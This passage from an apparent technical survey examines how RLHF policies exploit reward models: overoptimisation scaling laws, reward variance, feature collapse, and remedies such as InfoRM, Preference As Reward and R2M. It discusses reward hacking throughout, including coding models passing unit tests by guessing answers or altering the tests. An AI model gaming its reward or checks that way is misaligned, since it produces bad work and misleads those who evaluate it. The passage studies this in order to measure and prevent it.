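These examples assume that the collapsed scores apply to the policy's responses. But those responses are new, so collapse on the training data matters only if it carries over to them. In Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the spacing did carry over, but only to 16 questions similar to the training ones.

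A reward model's accuracy can differ considerably between the policy's own responses and those of other models. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs of such responses on new prompts, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses correctly ranked 66% of the policy's pairs. A benchmark of other models' responses could therefore miss damage that affects the policy, or show damage that doesn't affect it.

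The best scores can also change as the policy changes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best Bradley–Terry scores depend on which responses are compared. In the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, the best scores are equal if all three comparisons are equally common. If the data compare only A and B, the best score for A is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) higher than for B. A policy that then starts writing C would make these scores wrong, even if the reward model had fitted its training data perfectly and its features had not collapsed.

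### Overoptimisation without overtraining

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard account of how policies exploit reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those models. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell.

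The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, so badly spaced scores can't explain the fall under best-of-$n$. The reward model must have ranked some poor responses above better ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this account. They analyse a simplified problem in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

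$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 0.1%, the bound stops rising at a KL divergence of about 6.4. Moving the policy further can't raise the bound and may lead to overoptimisation.

The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model, so better feature geometry couldn't improve on it. But in the simplified problem, knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between responses through shared features, so the theory leaves out the ability that feature collapse would damage.

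Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data using reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and labels from a gold model with 70 billion. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, the best gold reward rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. But $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% as $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000, and for the smallest model $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and didn't train a policy.

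Each of these reward models was trained for a single pass over its data, so the amount of data can limit how much a policy gains even without overtraining.

Larger reward models also seem to help even when they have no reward head and judge responses by writing text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger judges and larger policies were both associated with better results. The fit covers only 16 configurations, and the researchers used the same learned evaluator to choose the checkpoints.

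Xie and colleagues improved best-of-$n$ selection by correcting the loss for feature distance, a result that connects geometry more directly with the choice of responses. Best-of-$n$ ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, so the gain must have come from better ranking. It was largest when they combined the correction with label smoothing, which by itself weakens the already small updates for pairs with similar features. But the correction changed the training updates as well as the geometry, so these results don't show that small distances directly caused poor choices.

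### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher if it barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. When the variance is small, the gradient that trains the policy is small too. It also can't grow quickly during training, because its higher derivatives are small as well. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower bound tenfold.

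To test this, they trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. The released reward model ArmoRM supplied the true rewards. They trained the other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also created a perfectly accurate but ineffective teacher by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order.

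| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True rewards | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

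The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. This comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

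The best reward model also depended on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, so its variance has to be measured on the policy it will train. In further experiments with released reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

Reward collapse doesn't necessarily lower the variance of the rewards. In the factual question, the variance is 0.16 with the true scores and 0.14 with the collapsed ones, so the policy would learn at a similar speed but towards partly wrong answers. Training to near-zero loss also widens the gaps between the scores of training responses, which would tend to raise the variance if the wider gaps carried over to new responses.

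Feature compression is more likely to lower the reward variance. When Puri and Prakash retrained a Llama reward model, the spread of its raw scores shrank by a factor of three to six. A fourfold reduction in spread would cut the variance by a factor of 16 and raise the lower bound on training time by a factor of 2.5. If the reduction were uniform, a developer could undo it by multiplying all the scores by four, and Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models to a common scale for this reason. Rescaling would not restore distinctions the model had lost, such as between a correct program and a copy with one wrong line.

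Low reward variance can also come from the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a whole group of responses late in training, when the responses have become more alike. The reward model's weights may not have changed, so shrinking score gaps during policy training are weak evidence that it has collapsed.

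### Joint Reward Modeling

The closest experiment to a test of whether feature variety affects policy training comes from image editing. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-VL, to score edited images. One version learned only from a ranking loss on 200,000 comparisons. Another, called JRM, also learned to write explanations of what was right or wrong with each edit:

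$$L=0.3\,L_{\text{rank}}+0.7\,L_{\text{LM}}.$$

GPT-5 wrote the explanations used in training. JRM doesn't generate text when it scores an image, so scoring takes no more compute than with the ranking-only model. The Generalizable Reward Model described earlier applies a similar language term to the responses rather than to explanations.

The researchers measured effective rank on outputs from the image editor OmniGen2. They then used the reward models to train OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. The EditReward-Bench and MMRB2 columns give each reward model's accuracy, in percent, at judging images on those benchmarks. The last two columns show how much OmniGen2 improved on two editing benchmarks, from starting scores of 6.42 and 3.44.

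| Training signal | Effective rank | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | GEdit-Bench gain | ImageEdit-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 46.86 | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Ranking and neutral captions | 78.67 | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Ranking and shuffled explanations | – | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Ranking and explanations written without the score | – | 84.0 | 68.2 | – | – |
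| JRM | 91.77 | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

JRM had almost twice the effective rank of the ranking-only model, and the policy trained with it gained more than twice as much on ImageEdit-Bench. Three repeated policy runs with JRM gave average gains of 0.95 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. The runs with the ranking-only model were not repeated, so the smaller difference on GEdit-Bench is less certain. Larger gaps between scores probably can't explain the results, because group-relative training removes the scale of the scores.

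But the comparison doesn't isolate geometry as the cause. The explanations taught the model which regions of an image to inspect and what counts as a mistake. That knowledge could improve the scores directly, and the higher effective rank could be a by-product. A reward model trained on JRM's explanations shuffled onto the wrong images was worse than one trained on rankings alone, which shows that the content of the explanations matters.

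Effective rank is available for only three models, and knowledge and feature variety increased together across them. The shuffled model's effective rank would have been especially useful. A value as high as JRM's would show that feature variety alone isn't enough, while a low value would leave geometry as a possible explanation.

JRM had the highest effective rank, but the caption model scored slightly higher on isotropy, a measure of how evenly features spread over directions. For the ranking-only model and JRM, the effective rank equals the exponential of the reported spectral entropy, as defined earlier. The caption model's reported entropy of 4.1023 would imply an effective rank of about 60, but its reported effective rank is 78.67, so one of the two figures seems to be wrong.

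It's also unclear whether ranking reduced the variety of features or language training increased it, because Yang and colleagues don't report an effective rank for the original Qwen3-VL. They trained both reward models for ten epochs, which is long for the field, and didn't vary the length of training. The effective rank of 47 is far above the 1 that full collapse onto a line would give, but it was measured on new images, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether the ranking loss came close to zero.

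A better experiment would train policies on checkpoints of one reward model from before and after overtraining, matched for accuracy on the policy's own responses. If the later checkpoint had a lower effective rank and produced a worse policy, there would be much more reason to suspect that collapse caused the harm.

### When compression helps

Results from a different kind of reward model suggest that compression is not always harmful. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compress a reward model's features on purpose in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their model, InfoRM, passes the features through an information bottleneck, a small random vector from which another network computes the score. Training favours a vector that predicts preferences and penalises any other information it retains about the response.

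With Llama2-7B as the language model, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on new pairs from its training distribution (73.7% against 73.6% on helpfulness), but more accurate on RewardBench (68.7% against 64.9%). In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the one trained with the standard reward model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.9%. InfoRM also led to shorter responses, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the bias towards length.

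Part of the InfoRM policy's advantage came from weak regularisation of the standard method. With a KL penalty and Qwen2.5-7B, the standard method won 37.8% of Miao and colleagues' comparisons on harmlessness prompts, and InfoRM won 29.7%.

Whether compression helps or harms therefore seems to depend on which features it removes, which effective rank doesn't measure. A reward model is better off without features that encode length or an authoritative tone if they don't reflect quality, but it needs the features that distinguish a sound medical answer from a harmful one. In Puri and Prakash's experiments, those features moved much closer together.

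### Remedies during policy training

One remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes its scores before they reach the policy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes Preference As Reward, which compares each score with those of $M$ reference responses:

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref},j}\big).$$

The result is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the new response would beat a reference response. It can't exceed 1, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score. If the only reference scores 0, two responses with scores of 5 and 10 get new rewards of 0.993 and 0.99995. This limits the damage from the huge margins that overtraining can produce, but it also leaves almost no signal for telling good responses apart.

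The method can't repair reward collapse because it never changes the order of responses to a prompt and barely changes the spacing of their scores when those scores span a narrow range. With a single reference at 0, the collapsed scores for the factual question become about (0.73, 0.69, 0.62, 0.54, 0.5), so the wrong answer ranked second still scores close to the right one.

Another remedy penalizes responses with unusual features. Miao and colleagues calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each of the policy's responses from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model usually lay far from the rest, so the researchers reduce the reward in proportion to the distance. They also track the proportion of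 outliers during training and suggest stopping when it rises sharply.

The outliers were informative only in the compressed space. In a standard reward model, unusual features didn't reliably indicate exploitation. The method would also work poorly after a full collapse, because if all the features lay on one line along the reward head, the distance would show only whether a response had an unusual score, which the developer already knows. A detector therefore needs features that also vary somewhat in directions other than the one that determines the score.

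Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, combines the reward model's last-token vector with hidden states from the policy. It retrains the reward head and the small module that combines the vectors, but keeps the reward model's language model frozen. Adding R2M to RLOO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

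R2M could restore distinctions that the policy's features still contain and the reward model's features have lost. But it uses no new human labels. It treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as chosen and rejected, so if the reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of response, the update may reinforce the mistake.

R2M also includes a term meant to counter nearly identical scores within a group. It standardises the scores, converts them to probabilities with a softmax and penalises the entropy of the result. Because of the standardisation, the term depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, not their absolute sizes. For five responses, the entropy is about 0.90 for scores of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and 1.25 for (1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0). The term therefore favours one response that scores well above the rest in every group, which suits the factual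 question but not a prompt with several equally good answers. Song and colleagues identified the same weakness in a common ranking loss.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels doesn't remove the risk either. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study reward models retrained on the policy's latest responses. The policy's output then determines what the reward model learns next, but standard training ignores this influence. The policy can exploit an error in the reward model and produce data that reinforces the error. The paper calls this feedback loop alignment collapse, and the term doesn't refer to features converging.

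The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a penalty based on how a response would change the reward model at the next update. It prevented the cycle in small simulations and in an experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum at finite weights. Without regularisation, the Bradley–Terry loss has no such minimum once the model can rank every training pair correctly.

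### Whether any single score invites exploitation

Collapse is largely irrelevant under a rival explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis proposed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It attributes exploitation to compressing many human aims into one simple score, so that responses that differ in important ways can receive the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally well. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce, and retraining the evaluator may stabilise its blind spots instead of removing them.

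On this view, a policy can still exploit a reward model whose features are healthy. Automatic checkers support the argument. A unit test has no learned features that could collapse, yet a coding model can satisfy it by guessing the answer or altering the test. Earlier theoretical work cited by Aouad and colleagues also found that a proxy is completely safe from exploitation only under very restrictive conditions, essentially when it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

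Using a single number doesn't cause the problem by itself, though. Wang and colleagues also write the true objective as a single number, $r^\star(x,y)$, so giving the same score to two responses that are equally good overall does no harm, however different they are. The harm comes from giving equal scores to responses of different quality, or from ranking them in the wrong order.

Collapse could therefore make exploitation worse without being its original cause. If training merges the features of a valid proof and a fabricated one, the reward model can no longer separate them, and the policy has more ways to score well with bad work. Reward collapse usually preserves the order of the scores and changes only the gaps between them, so it gives the policy fewer new errors to exploit unless scores tie. The hypothesis doesn't predict how much collapse would add to exploitation. Measuring that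 would require training policies on reward models that are equally accurate but have different feature geometry.
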